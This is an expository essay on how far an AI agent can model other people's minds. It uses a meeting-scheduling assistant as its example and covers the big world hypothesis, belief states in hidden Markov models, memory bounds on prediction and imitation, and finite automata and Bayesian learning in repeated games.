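# How much of other minds an AI agent can model, and how much it needs to

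## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

An AI agent that works among people and other AI systems depends on what they believe, want and are about to do, none of which it can observe. Suppose an assistant with access to a company's calendars and e-mail has to find an hour for a meeting between an engineer, a lawyer, an accountant, a sales manager and a trainee. The calendars show which hours are free, but not that the engineer takes his daughter to school every morning, that the sales manager will drop any appointment when a client calls, that the lawyer thinks the meeting is a waste of time, or that the trainee will accept any hour because she is nervous about refusing.

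For an assistant scheduling a meeting among five people, rooms and time zones are easier to model than the people's minds, each of which may be more complicated than the assistant. Could a learning system with no special component for other minds represent all five in full? Would it need to, in order to find a good meeting time? If full representation is impossible, that matters only to the extent that good action requires it.

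### Agents, states and beliefs

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) uses "agent" to mean a decision maker whose actions influence some system and which prefers some states of that system to others. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. "Propose the earliest hour that is free in all five calendars" is a complete policy for the assistant, though a poor one. An "other agent" is any person or AI system in an agent's surroundings that chooses its own actions, so the five people are other agents to the assistant. Another agent is a partner if it shares the agent's goal and an opponent if its goal conflicts. The engineer is a partner because they want the meeting to happen, and the lawyer is an opponent to the extent that they would rather it did not.

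*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward, describes the environment and the agent as each having a state. The environment's state, *w*, is hidden. It changes partly in response to the agent's actions, and the agent learns about it only through observations. The agent keeps its own state, *z*, and applies its policy to *z* to pick an action. At every step it updates *z* by predicting what will come next, then correcting the prediction using what it observes. In *Continual (Never-Ending) Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture on agents that never stop learning, Precup calls *z* the agent state and warns that this summary will always lose information in a large world. For example, the assistant's summary might record that the engineer refused nine o'clock twice, but not why.

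Internal state is a wider notion, covering everything inside an agent that affects what it will do, which means its memory, beliefs, goals and the rule that turns them into actions. The engineer's internal state includes his thoughts about the school run, how rested he is and his opinion of the accountant. All of this belongs to *w*, the part of the world the assistant has to guess at.

An agent's world model is whatever in it allows it to predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. People disagree about how freely to use the term. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that large language models mimic people, whereas reinforcement learning is about understanding the world. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that a system could hardly emulate trillions of words of internet text without building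 a world model. In a follow-up piece for the podcast, Patel objected to defining the term by the process thought necessary to produce a world model, since the obvious test is what the system can do. His usage is more convenient because it lets us find out by experiment where an agent's predictions come from.

The assistant cannot see the engineer's reasons, so the best it can do is assign probabilities to them. A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states that another process might be in, given the observations so far. Suppose the assistant considers two explanations for the refusals: either the engineer has a standing duty in the mornings and would refuse nine o'clock nine times in ten, or he is just busy and would refuse it three times in ten. The assistant starts by giving the standing duty a probability of 0.2. Two refusals in a row have a probability of 0.81 if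 there is a duty and 0.09 if there is none. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.162 and 0.072, so the probability of a standing duty rises to 0.162 / (0.162 + 0.072), or about 0.69. Each new observation updates the belief state in this way. *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation* (2012) presents a policy as a map from belief states to (distributions over) actions, and the assistant's policy can take this form.

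Exact belief states grow quickly with the number of people. If each of the five people could have any of ten sets of priorities, the assistant has to track 10⁵, or 100,000, combinations. It could instead keep a separate list of ten probabilities for each person, which takes only 50 numbers, but it would then lose every connection between people, such as the trainee's habit of agreeing with whatever the sales manager prefers.

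Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. An assistant has at least a little theory of mind if it infers that an engineer is refusing a meeting time because of a duty he cannot move, and concludes that he would accept ten o'clock. An assistant that relies only on a table of his past refusals by hour of the day has none, however accurate its predictions.

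### A world with other minds in it

The current form of the doubt that any agent could fully represent other minds comes from Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed. In *The Big World Hypothesis* (2024), they proposed that in many decision-making problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relates their argument that growth in computing power does not close this gap, because the world becomes more complex at the same time. The computing power that could run a larger simulator also lets people deploy more complex agents, which a full simulation would have to include. If the company gets an assistant ten times as large, the five people may soon have assistants ten times as large to answer their e-mail.

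In *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a talk presented by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), Sutton described OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), his proposed design for an agent that learns continually from its own experience. He argued that the world contains billions of other agents, and that what goes on in the minds of one's friends, lovers and enemies matters. No agent can hold all of that, so its value function (its estimate of future reward) can only be approximate, its policy will fall short of the best one, and its world model has to simplify heavily. The world's rules will also appear to change, because the agent sees only part of what drives the world. For example, if the engineer behaves differently in July because the schools have closed, the assistant may see only that the engineer seems like a different person.

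Sutton has since relied on this point more heavily. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said the world is obviously massively more complex than any agent because it contains many other agents. He told the investors interviewing him that he cared what was going on in their minds at that moment, and that nobody could give him synthetic data about it. In a lecture at MIT, he argued that truly modelling other people is intractable because their minds are just as complex as one's own, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

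If an agent is part of the world it models, a complete model of that world would have to include the agent itself in every detail. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that such a self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent. A complete model of a second agent of the same size would likewise seem to leave no room for anything else.

This last step is weaker than it looks, because equally complex minds can have much in common. If the other agent is a copy of the same program, an agent doesn't need a second copy in memory; it can run itself on the other's inputs. People also share a great deal with each other, and someone who guesses that a colleague with a sick child wants to go home is presumably using mental processes they already have. But the assistant can't get the engineer's particular memories and current circumstances this way, and it will never observe most of them. Running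 the shared processes also takes time. The case against completely reproducing another mind therefore still holds, but it rests more on these hidden details and the time computation takes than on other minds being as complex as one's own.

Javed and Sutton's paper also states the opposing view, that real problems have simple solutions and a large enough agent can represent them. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* pairs the big world hypothesis with a different rival, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which is roughly that models trained on enough varied data converge on a common representation of reality. If so, an agent trained in a rich enough range of simulations should carry its skill over to the real world without further learning. Precup presents the big-world perspective sympathetically, but she also asks her students whether researchers who adopt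 it are handicapping themselves too much.

How much the two sides disagree depends on which version of the hypothesis they are discussing. It is hard to deny that the world is much larger than the agent, and *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* formalises this idea with an agent that is limited by being part of its environment. In an earlier seminar talk, summarised by Amii, Javed made the stronger claim that the agent cannot represent the optimal value function and policy even with infinite data. The world's size alone does not establish this. The company may employ ten thousand people, but the best hour for these five still fits on one line of a calendar. Size rules out the best action only if the details the agent leaves out affect what it should do. Details about other agents sometimes do, as when the sales manager's client rings, but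 how often is an empirical question.

### Three things "capturing" a mind can mean

Saying that an agent models another mind may mean that it reproduces the other's internal state, predicts the other's behaviour, or acts well towards the other. Arguments about one of these often do not apply to the others.

A lawyer has refused every Friday afternoon meeting for a year, and an AI assistant correctly predicts that he will refuse the next one. He may have a train to catch, a religious observance, or a dislike of Fridays. Models of him based on any of these reasons are behaviourally equivalent as long as the meetings stay as they are, meaning that they predict the same replies even though they attribute different reasons to him. If the company moves its meetings online, the model based on the train will predict that he now accepts, while the one based on religious observance will predict that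 he still refuses. The assistant could therefore predict his replies without modelling his actual reasons, but only under the conditions in which it had observed him.

Something similar happens with world models that have no people in them. A 2024 NeurIPS paper, whose abstract We Count carries, examined generative models in game playing, logic puzzles and navigation. The models did well on existing tests for world models, but the paper's new measures of how far a model has recovered the underlying logic of its domain showed that they were much less coherent than they had appeared. This incoherence can make a model fail on a task only subtly different from one it handles well.

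Reproducing a mind exactly does not guarantee that an agent can predict what it will do either. With an exact copy of the sales manager's mind at nine o'clock, the assistant still would not know whether a client will ring at ten. To predict the manager's decision, the assistant would also need the manager's inputs, and it would have to finish running the copy before the manager finished deciding.

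The gap between predicting people and acting well matters most in practice, and an agent can do either without the other. The trainee is the easiest of the five to predict, since she accepts everything. An assistant that relies on this will book her at seven in the morning, be right that she accepts, and treat her badly. An assistant that instead sends round six possible hours and picks the one that everybody marks as convenient may do very well without having predicted a single reply. Researchers commonly measure how well an agent acts by its regret, which is how much less reward it gets than the best policy they compare it with. This measure is only as good as the reward it uses. If the reward counts acceptances, booking the trainee at seven has zero regret, even though it treats her badly.

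Even when an agent forms beliefs about others, it may use very little of the information in them to make a choice. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) describes an agent that chooses between two decisions. It gives a decision the value 1 if the corresponding belief is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, then takes the decision with the higher value. Beliefs of 0.55 and 0.95 therefore lead it to the same action. Similarly, the assistant may propose eleven o'clock whether the probability that the engineer has morning duty is 0.69 or 0.99, in which case refining the estimate would not change the proposal.

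More information can even do harm when an agent reacts to it without inferring what else it implies. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) defines the value of perception, in a narrow sense, as the reduction in risk when a decision maker reacts to what it perceives but does not use it to predict what it cannot perceive. In the paper's numerical example, the best fixed action, chosen without looking, has an expected loss of 0, while the policy that looks and reacts has an expected loss of 0.02, so perception has negative value. In its driving example, a car that responds only to what it can see of a truck's behaviour may make a dangerous change into the left lane, while a car that never observed the truck and followed common sense would have stayed in its lane. Inferring the cause of the truck's behaviour could prevent the mistake, but so could caution, which takes much less computation.

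### Two ways to build an agent

Should designers give an agent a component for modelling other minds, or leave it to learn about them as it learns about everything else? The case for leaving it to learn rests on a lesson that Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew from seventy years of AI research. He argued that general methods that use computation have won in the end because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his view, researchers tend to work as if the amount of computation available were fixed, so they build in their own knowledge of the subject, which satisfies them at first but later holds back progress. In his MIT lecture, he gave the example of computer vision, where systems that learned their own image processing overtook systems that people had programmed with skills such as detecting edges.

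Sutton's essay argues that researchers should stop trying to find simple ways to think about things like space, objects, symmetries and "multiple agents". He says designers should build in only the methods that let an agent find good approximations to these things for itself. In practice this points to a general-purpose learning architecture, a learner with no built-in part for other minds, such as a recurrent network or a transformer trained on prediction or reward. Anything it learns to represent about others is an implicit model, meaning information that the network was not explicitly designed to represent.

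The other tradition starts from how people seem to understand each other. The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum described understanding an action as planning in reverse. An observer assumes that others choose actions that serve their goals, given their beliefs. The observer works out what each combination of goal and belief would lead them to do, then uses the rules of probability to infer their goals and beliefs from what they did. The calculation about the engineer's refusals had the same form, but here the figures of nine in ten and three in ten would come from a model of how he plans his mornings. Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2016) argued more broadly, in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, that machines should start with some intuitive grasp of physics and psychology, as infants appear to, and build on it by learning. *Building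 Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024) draws on this work for machines meant to think alongside humans. An agent of this kind has an explicit model of others, which is a separate component that represents them.

Built-in structure lets an assistant learn a lot from few observations. After two refusals and one mention of a school, an assistant that represents beliefs and goals explicitly can predict that the engineer will be free at nine during the holidays, which it could not learn from a table of refusals. The risk is that the built-in assumption about how people plan is wrong. The trainee accepts early meetings because she is afraid to refuse, and an assistant that treats every action as evidence of a preference will conclude that she likes early mornings. Its designers can add fear of refusing to the list of possible motives, but they will then have to add the next motive they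 forgot, much as Sutton predicts in his essay. A general learner doesn't depend on such a list, but it may need far more experience to make the same predictions, and the number of meetings in an office is limited.

Neither side holds the extreme form of its position. Lake and colleagues wanted learning as well as built-in structure. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton saw no conflict in principle between prior knowledge and learning, but said that people attached to prior knowledge had historically played down learning. Large language models are hard to assign to either side. Their architecture has no part reserved for other minds, so by that test they are general learners, yet their training text consists largely of people describing what they and others think and want. Sutton counts them as both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they scale with computation but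 also rely on human knowledge. A language model that does well at reading people would therefore show that a built-in component is unnecessary, but not whether an agent could learn as much from its own experience alone.

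## How much memory it takes to predict another agent

The easiest agent to study is one that ignores whoever is predicting it. Suppose the accountant, one of the five people whose meeting the assistant has to arrange, is in either a good or a bad mood each time the assistant asks him for an hour. He says yes with probability 9/10 in a good mood and 1/10 in a bad mood. His mood stays the same from one request to the next with probability 4/5. The assistant sees his answers but never his moods, and nothing it does affects either.

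This makes the accountant a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states, each making some visible outputs more likely than others. "Markov" means that his next mood depends only on his current one. *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026) uses the same numbers for an alarm whose rate depends on a hidden operating regime.

A program that only imitated the accountant would need one bit of memory, for his mood, and a supply of random numbers. A program that predicts him has to infer his mood from his answers, which can take much more memory than he uses.

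### Why predicting can take more memory than acting

*Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a mouse running from a fox. The mouse has to generate a path and the fox has to predict it. The researchers ask whether some paths are easier to generate than to predict, and they study this using random sequences of two symbols instead of paths. Their predictor must give the exact probability of every possible future after any past, whereas their generator only has to produce each next symbol with the right probability.

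Computational mechanics is a theory that puts two pasts in the same group if they give the same probabilities for everything that could come next. Each group is a predictive state (also called a "causal state"), and the smallest exact predictor has one state for each group.

One of their processes is the perturbed coin, a sequence of heads and tails in which each result differs from the last with some fixed probability, say 0.45. Only the last result matters for prediction, so there are two predictive states. They are equally common, so remembering which one applies takes a full bit, even if the probability is 0.49 or 0.4999. The memory needed drops to zero only at exactly one half, where past results don't help the fox predict the next one.

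The mouse can manage with less memory, as an earlier construction by Löhr shows for probabilities a little under one half. Differing from the last result with probability 0.45 is equivalent to tossing a fair coin nine times in ten and otherwise repeating the last result. The mouse can decide which to do next as soon as it has moved, and if it will toss, it can forget its last move. Its memory then holds "toss" 90% of the time, "repeat heads" 5% of the time and "repeat tails" 5% of the time, which averages about 0.57 bits by Shannon's entropy formula. Ruebeck and colleagues found the smallest generator for every process of this kind. For the perturbed coin, it has two states and stores less than both the predictor and Löhr's machine at every bias except one half.

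The fox can't use the mouse's shortcut because it doesn't know what the mouse has decided. But the fox's full bit of memory improves its predictions very little. If it always guesses that the mouse will repeat its last move, it is right 55% of the time, and at a probability of 0.4999, losing its memory altogether would hardly affect its accuracy. The gap between the memory the fox needs and the memory the mouse needs is largest where the sequence is closest to pure chance. The fox needs a full bit there only because the definition requires exactly correct probabilities. The mouse's saving is also an average over many copies of the process, so a single mouse with two possible states still needs one bit of memory.

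### Two moods, infinitely many beliefs

For the accountant, exact prediction costs far more than one bit, because earlier answers still carry information about his mood after the latest one is in. The assistant can summarise them all in one number, *u*, the probability that he will be in a good mood at the next request. This is its belief state, and it puts the chance of a yes at 0.1 + 0.8*u*. After a yes, the assistant updates its belief to

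0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9*u* / (0.1 + 0.8*u*)

and after a no, to

0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1*u* / (0.9 − 0.8*u*).

Each fraction is the probability that he was in a good mood when he answered, calculated by the same rule as in the example of the engineer's mornings. The 0.2 and the 0.6 account for the chance that his mood changes before the next request.

If the assistant starts from a belief of 0.5 that he is in a good mood, a yes raises the probability that he was in a good mood to 0.9. He changes his mood one time in five, so the belief for the next request is 0.74. A second yes raises it only to about 0.777, and the chance of a mood change keeps it from rising above about 0.782 however many yeses follow. If the first yes is followed by a no, the belief falls to about 0.344.

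No two records of the same length lead to the same belief, so the number of possible beliefs doubles with each answer, reaching 1,024 after ten answers and more than a million after twenty. Whatever the earlier answers were, the belief after a yes lies between about 0.615 and 0.784, and after a no between about 0.216 and 0.385. Each band splits into two narrower ones depending on the answer before that, and so on without end. An exact predictor therefore needs infinitely many states, even though the man's mood is a single bit.

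The statistician David Blackwell established in the 1950s that the beliefs of someone observing even a simple hidden Markov model can form an uncountably infinite set. *Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) describes infinitely many predictive states as the generic case for processes that finite hidden Markov models generate. It also gives an exception, in which the observer of a two-state generator passes through infinitely many beliefs although the output is a fair coin. All of those beliefs give the same probabilities for the next symbol, so one predictive state is enough. Such cases are rare, and one can find them by checking whether different beliefs lead to different predictions.

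An infinite count of states doesn't show how fast the memory grows as the observer makes finer distinctions, so Jurgens and Crutchfield measure that growth. They divide the space of possible beliefs into cells of width *ε* and calculate the average information needed to identify the cell the belief is in. For small *ε*, this grows in proportion to log(1/*ε*), and they call the constant of proportionality the statistical complexity dimension. It is at most *N* − 1 for a generator with *N* hidden states. The accountant has two hidden states, so once the cells are small, the assistant needs at most about one more bit each time their width is halved. This is a much more manageable requirement than an infinite number of states, provided that small errors in the belief stay small.

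### What rounding the belief costs

Suppose the assistant can store only five beliefs: 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. After each answer it applies the correct formula to its stored belief and rounds the result to the nearest of the five. For the answers yes, no, no, yes, yes, this gives:

| Latest answer | Exact belief | Stored belief | Exact chance of a yes next | Chance from stored belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
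| (start) | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| yes | 0.740 | 0.80 | 0.692 | 0.74 |
| no | 0.344 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.38 |
| no | 0.233 | 0.20 | 0.286 | 0.26 |
| yes | 0.639 | 0.65 | 0.611 | 0.62 |
| yes | 0.765 | 0.80 | 0.712 | 0.74 |

The errors do not accumulate. Checking every combination of answers shows that the stored belief is never more than 0.06 from the exact one, so the predicted chance of a yes is never off by more than five percentage points, however long the record. After the first answer the assistant uses only four of the five levels, so it needs two bits. From the second answer on, those levels record the last two answers. A level of 0.8 means two yeses, 0.65 means a no and then a yes, and so on. Someone who remembered only the accountant's last two replies would therefore predict him nearly as well as someone who remembered every reply and reasoned perfectly.

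Old errors fade because each new answer brings fresh evidence and the mood keeps changing. Suppose two observers start with beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8. After one yes their beliefs are 0.615 and 0.784, after a second 0.761 and 0.782, and after a third 0.780 and 0.782. Feng and Meng prove that beliefs converge like this in any known hidden Markov model with positive transition probabilities, meaning every hidden state can lead to every other in a single step. They measure the distance between two beliefs by the difference in their log odds. For the accountant, each update shrinks this distance by at least 40%. If each rounding adds an error of at most *η*, the total error is at most *η* + 0.6*η* + 0.36*η* + …, which is 2.5*η*.

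With a good enough belief, the assistant can then answer any question about the future. The probability of two noes in a row is 0.026 if he is in a good mood at the next request and 0.666 if he is in a bad one. The assistant averages the two, weighted by its belief, to get the overall probability. An exact belief of 0.344 gives 0.446, and the stored belief of 0.35 gives 0.442. The same calculation works for questions about the next thousand requests, with different probabilities for the two moods. The belief enters the calculation only once, so its error does not grow with how far ahead the assistant predicts.

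Feng and Meng conclude that about log(1/*ε*) bits are enough to give the probability of every future event to within a relative error of about *ε*. For two hidden states, they also prove that no observer can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their construction uses 29 states, which fit in five bits, to get every probability for the accountant right to within about 10%, and they show that no observer can do this with fewer than six states. The five-level assistant falls short because, after an opening yes, it puts the chance of a no at 0.26 instead of 0.308.

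Rounding a belief is often better than keeping a fixed number of recent answers, although the two are equivalent in this example. *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2017) compares them. The number of states grows as a power of the accuracy with either method, but for a record of recent outputs the exponent can be arbitrarily large if the influence of the past fades slowly. If the accountant's moods lasted for months and his answers only hinted at them, the assistant would have to keep a long record of answers, while its belief about his mood would still be a single number.

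People also have traits that never change, and the theorem doesn't cover these. Feng and Meng compare two hidden states that produce a given signal with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. If the process can switch between them, even rarely, the starting state has only a limited effect on the probability of a run of signals, however long the run. If it can never switch, the log of the ratio between the run's probabilities from the two starting states grows in proportion to the run's length. If the lawyer in the earlier example refuses Friday afternoons because of a religious observance, that would be a state that never switches. The assistant may learn about it easily, since every refusal is more evidence, but it can't rely on old errors about it to fade.

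For modelling a whole mind, the number of hidden states matters more than either of these points. In Feng and Meng's construction, the number of bits grows logarithmically with the required accuracy, but it also grows in proportion to the number of hidden states minus one. A mind with just twenty independent features, each either on or off, would have more than a million hidden states, and the general construction would store a number for nearly every one. A cleverer summary might need far fewer numbers, because the features are independent and many may make no difference to behaviour. The matching lower bound covers only two hidden states, so this work doesn't establish how much memory a predictor of a complicated mind must have.

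### Imitating someone over many steps

An assistant might also want to rehearse a hundred requests in advance, making up the accountant's answers as it goes. It draws an answer at random using its current belief, updates the belief as if he had really given that answer, and draws the next one. Language models write in much the same way, feeding each word they have sampled back in before choosing the next. (Belief states of the kind described here also turn up inside trained transformers, which the section on language models takes up.)

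Rounding causes larger errors here. During a long run of yeses, the five-level assistant stays at a belief of 0.8 and gives each further yes a probability of 0.74, when the correct figure is about 0.726. That 2% error is harmless in one step, but it compounds over a hundred yeses, and the rehearsal makes the run about seven times too likely. If asked directly for the probability of a hundred yeses, the assistant could have averaged over the two moods using the same stored belief, and its answer would have been at most about 2% too high.

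Feng and Meng show that generating *T* steps with a total error of *ε* can take a memory of order log(*T*/*ε*) bits. Rounding the belief to a precision of about *ε*/*T* is enough, because *T* errors of that size add up to *ε*. They also show that some growth with *T* is unavoidable. A machine with *K* states can produce at most *K* different probability distributions for the next answer, while the true distribution takes infinitely many forms, so the machine loses a little accuracy at every step on average, and these losses add up.

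In practice, the extra memory is small for the accountant. With the same 10% standard, now applied to whole sequences of answers, their construction uses 257 states (nine bits) for 100 steps and 3,139 states (twelve bits) for 10,000, so rehearsing for a hundred times as long takes three more bits. The minimum may be lower, since the best lower bounds they found for these two cases are six and eleven states.

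The assistant can also avoid the dependence on *T* by drawing a mood for the accountant from its belief once. From then on, the mood changes and produces answers by the original rules, and the assistant never consults the belief again. Its approximate belief affects only the first draw, so later steps add no error. Feng and Meng call this private randomness, because the generator keeps a random mood that its visible answers do not determine. Simulating the accountant this way takes 31 states, or five bits, for a rehearsal of any length. An internal state that acts as his mood therefore helps the assistant imitate him well for a long time, but a belief about his mood is enough to answer questions about him.

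The extra memory is also unnecessary if one allows a fixed amount of error at each step instead of in total. Researchers commonly judge language models by perplexity, which depends on the average error per token (a word or part of one). A model can therefore have good perplexity and still drift far from what it is imitating over a long text. Feng and Meng extend their lower bound to a small recurrent model trained to continue text as a larger language model would. Everything the small model carries from one token to the next counts towards its memory, including any store of past tokens that grows with the text. They don't estimate how much memory real language models would need, since that depends on how much those models' next-token predictions vary.

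Some summaries of a person take little memory to record but much more to keep up to date. Recording that the accountant has accepted 301 of the last 512 requests takes ten bits. At the next request, the assistant has to add the new answer and remove the one that is now 513 requests old, so it must know what that answer was. Keeping an exact count for every possible history takes 512 bits. Feng and Meng studied an artificial source in which each answer is a noisy copy of the one 512 steps before. They found that 47 bits are enough to keep the count with a root-mean-square error of about 2.5, but that guaranteeing the error never exceeds that amount takes at least 102 bits. A belief about mood doesn't have this problem, because old answers lose their influence gradually.

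All these bounds assume that the assistant already knows how the accountant works. It starts with the figures 4/5, 9/10 and 1/10 and only has to track his mood. Feng and Meng count the memory a machine keeps between observations, but not the description of its update rule or the computation at each step. The bounds therefore don't show how many answers an assistant would need to learn the accountant's habits, or how long it would have to think. They also assume that he doesn't react to the assistant. If he noticed that it made all its awkward requests when it judged him to be in a good mood, and started refusing them, its predictions would change the process it was predicting. The next section covers this problem.

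### An agent that is part of its world

A learner in the real world doesn't get the rules in advance and has to fit inside the world it is learning about. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Alex Lewandowski and colleagues try to capture both facts. Their world can run any computer program, and all its parts follow the same local rule. An example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a program running on a finite patch of this grid. It receives inputs across the edge of the patch, changes its internal state and produces outputs.

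The hidden state of this world can take infinitely many values, but the agent's memory can't be larger than its patch. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that there are always patterns of input and output that the agent cannot produce. This is true however large the agent is, so there is no need to impose an outside limit on it, as earlier versions of the big world hypothesis did. But the proof doesn't show that the agent would ever want to produce the missing patterns, and the informal version of the hypothesis has the same gap.

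To study learning, they define a quantity called interactivity. It is the length of the shortest program that could produce the agent's future behaviour from scratch, minus the length of the shortest one that could do so given its past behaviour. It is high when the agent's behaviour is complicated but its past makes it predictable. No program can compute this exactly, so in practice they take the difference between the errors of two predictors, one that stops learning now and one that continues. They prove that an agent trying to maximise interactivity can do better with more capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could have. The second result follows almost directly from the definition, since the difference is zero when neither predictor learns.

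The agent in their experiment has no outside world and observes only its own actions. It has to keep producing behaviour that its predictor can learn but has not yet learned. They tried two kinds of deep network for choosing the actions, one purely linear and one with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component that turns negative values into zero. The linear network sustained its interactivity by producing waves whose shape kept changing. The ReLU network's performance collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear network improved a lot when made deeper and a little when made wider.

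Lewandowski and colleagues connect the collapse to loss of plasticity, the tendency of some networks to become worse at learning the longer they train. This is a reason to doubt that a standard deep network will keep adapting to a colleague whose habits change. The evidence is rather indirect, though, because no other agent takes part in the experiment, the predictor is linear, and an assistant arranging meetings has no reason to make its behaviour hard to predict.

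### What a smaller memory costs in a contest

A more practical question is how badly an agent does against an opponent with a much larger memory. Game theorists have studied this with finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the next state depends on the current one and on the other player's move. Two automata play the same zero-sum game repeatedly (one player's gain is the other's loss), and each one's score is its average payoff over all rounds.

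When two finite automata play matching pennies, each shows 0 or 1. The larger automaton (the one with more states) wins if the two match, and the smaller wins if they differ. In a single round, the smaller player can secure an even chance by choosing at random. Ben-Porath (1993) proved in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* that as both automata grow, the value of the repeated game (the average score when both sides play as well as they can) approaches that of the single round, even if the size of one automaton is a polynomial of the size of the other, such as its square or cube. With large automata, a player with a million states therefore has almost no lasting advantage over one with a thousand.

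A player exponentially larger than its opponent can predict the opponent's moves and respond as if it had seen them in advance. Neyman and Spencer (2008) located the threshold for this in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*. In matching pennies, it is about 2^*k* states against an opponent with *k* states, or about a trillion against an opponent with 40. With 2.001^*k* states the larger player wins almost every round in the limit, and with 1.999^*k* it does nearly as well. In other games, the 2 is replaced by the number of moves available to whichever player has fewer. How well the larger player can do at sizes well below the threshold was still an open problem in 2008.

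The larger player needs so many states almost entirely because it doesn't know which automaton it faces. If it did, it could match every move by running a copy, which would take only *k* states. The smaller player prevents this by picking its automaton at random before the game. The accountant's predictor needed so little memory partly because it had his rules from the start.

The larger automaton in Neyman and Spencer's proof never works out those rules either. It carries a list of close to 2^*k* random sequences of moves, each slightly longer than *k*, and tries them one after another. Over the course of one sequence, the smaller automaton must return to a state it has already been in. If the larger one also goes back to the corresponding place in its sequence, the two will repeat the same loop of moves forever. The larger automaton keeps the loop if it was winning nearly every round, and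 otherwise moves on to the next sequence. With so many sequences to try, it will almost certainly find a winning loop, and it can then predict its opponent's moves without any model of the opponent's other states.

*Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) uses the same fact to lower an upper bound for essentially the same game. The bound is on how many states a single automaton needs to beat every opponent with up to *n* states. An earlier theorem implied that *n*^(2*n*+2) × 2^*n* states would be enough, which is almost eight billion for *n* = 5. The paper shows that fewer are enough, because a player can play optimally without knowing the opponent's whole automaton.

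These results concern the average over an endless game, so the rounds a player loses while searching do not affect it. Neyman and Spencer did not work out how long their larger automaton would take to find a winning loop. *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman and Okada, 2000) covers the case where the larger player has unlimited memory. That player can win almost everything once the game lasts much longer than *k* log *k* rounds, where *k* is the number of states its opponent has. For an opponent with a thousand states, that means much longer than about ten thousand rounds.

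The smaller player is safe only if it chooses at random among a great many automata. If it has habits, its opponent has far fewer automata to search through, and a much smaller machine might be enough to find and exploit those habits. The results also concern pure conflict, where the smaller player gains by hiding its rules, which a partner usually has no reason to do. An assistant that wants to know when the accountant is free can ask him, which takes much less memory than inferring it from his refusals.

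## When agents try to predict each other

The accountant in the last section ignored whoever was predicting him, but suppose the lawyer, who does not want the meeting, starts avoiding the assistant. Each day the assistant calls him once, in the morning or the afternoon, and he is at his desk for only one of the two. The assistant gains a point if it reaches him and loses a point if it doesn't, and he gains whatever it loses. This is matching pennies again, with the assistant trying to match.

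If the assistant predicts that he will come in the morning, it should call then. If he predicts that it will reason this way, he should come in the afternoon. If the assistant predicts that, it should call in the afternoon, so he should come in the morning. Further reasoning only repeats these steps.

Game theorists avoid this circularity with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, each side picks morning or afternoon with equal probability. The assistant then can't predict which time the lawyer will pick, but it can predict the probabilities exactly, which is all that predicting a randomising player means here. The definition doesn't explain how two players with different ideas about each other would reach an equilibrium, though they might learn to by playing many times.

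### When Bayesian players learn to predict

Game theorists call a policy for a repeated game a strategy. Here a player holds a belief about which strategy the other player is using and updates it after every round. The player chooses the strategy with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the main positive result about such players in 1993. According to the survey article *Belief Learning*, they assumed that each player gives at least a tiny positive probability to the strategy the other is really using. Under this condition, which they called a grain of truth, each player learns to predict how the game will go, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

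A grain is enough because the assistant updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose it gives the lawyer's true strategy a probability of one in a thousand. It then gives any record of his behaviour at least a thousandth of the probability that someone who knew his strategy would give it. Measured in bits, its predictions can be worse than that person's by at most log₂ 1000, or about ten bits, in total, however long the game lasts. Persistent errors would eventually add up to more than ten bits, so the predictions must become accurate.

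The players learn only about situations that arise. The assistant may come to predict everything the lawyer actually does and still be wrong forever about what he would do if it sent a colleague to his office, because it never sends one. The theorem concerns only predicting behaviour, so neither player has to work out the other's strategy, let alone the thoughts behind it. The equilibrium can also be bad for both players.

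*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example in which the condition holds. Two players play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any one round, each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each believes that the other will cooperate until a round picked in advance, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response is to cooperate until the other's defection seems too close, then defect forever. This is a strategy of the same kind, so both beliefs contain a grain of truth. The players end up either cooperating forever or, from some point on, defecting forever. But if each also thinks the other might play tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the strategies they consider.

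### Why the grain of truth is hard to meet

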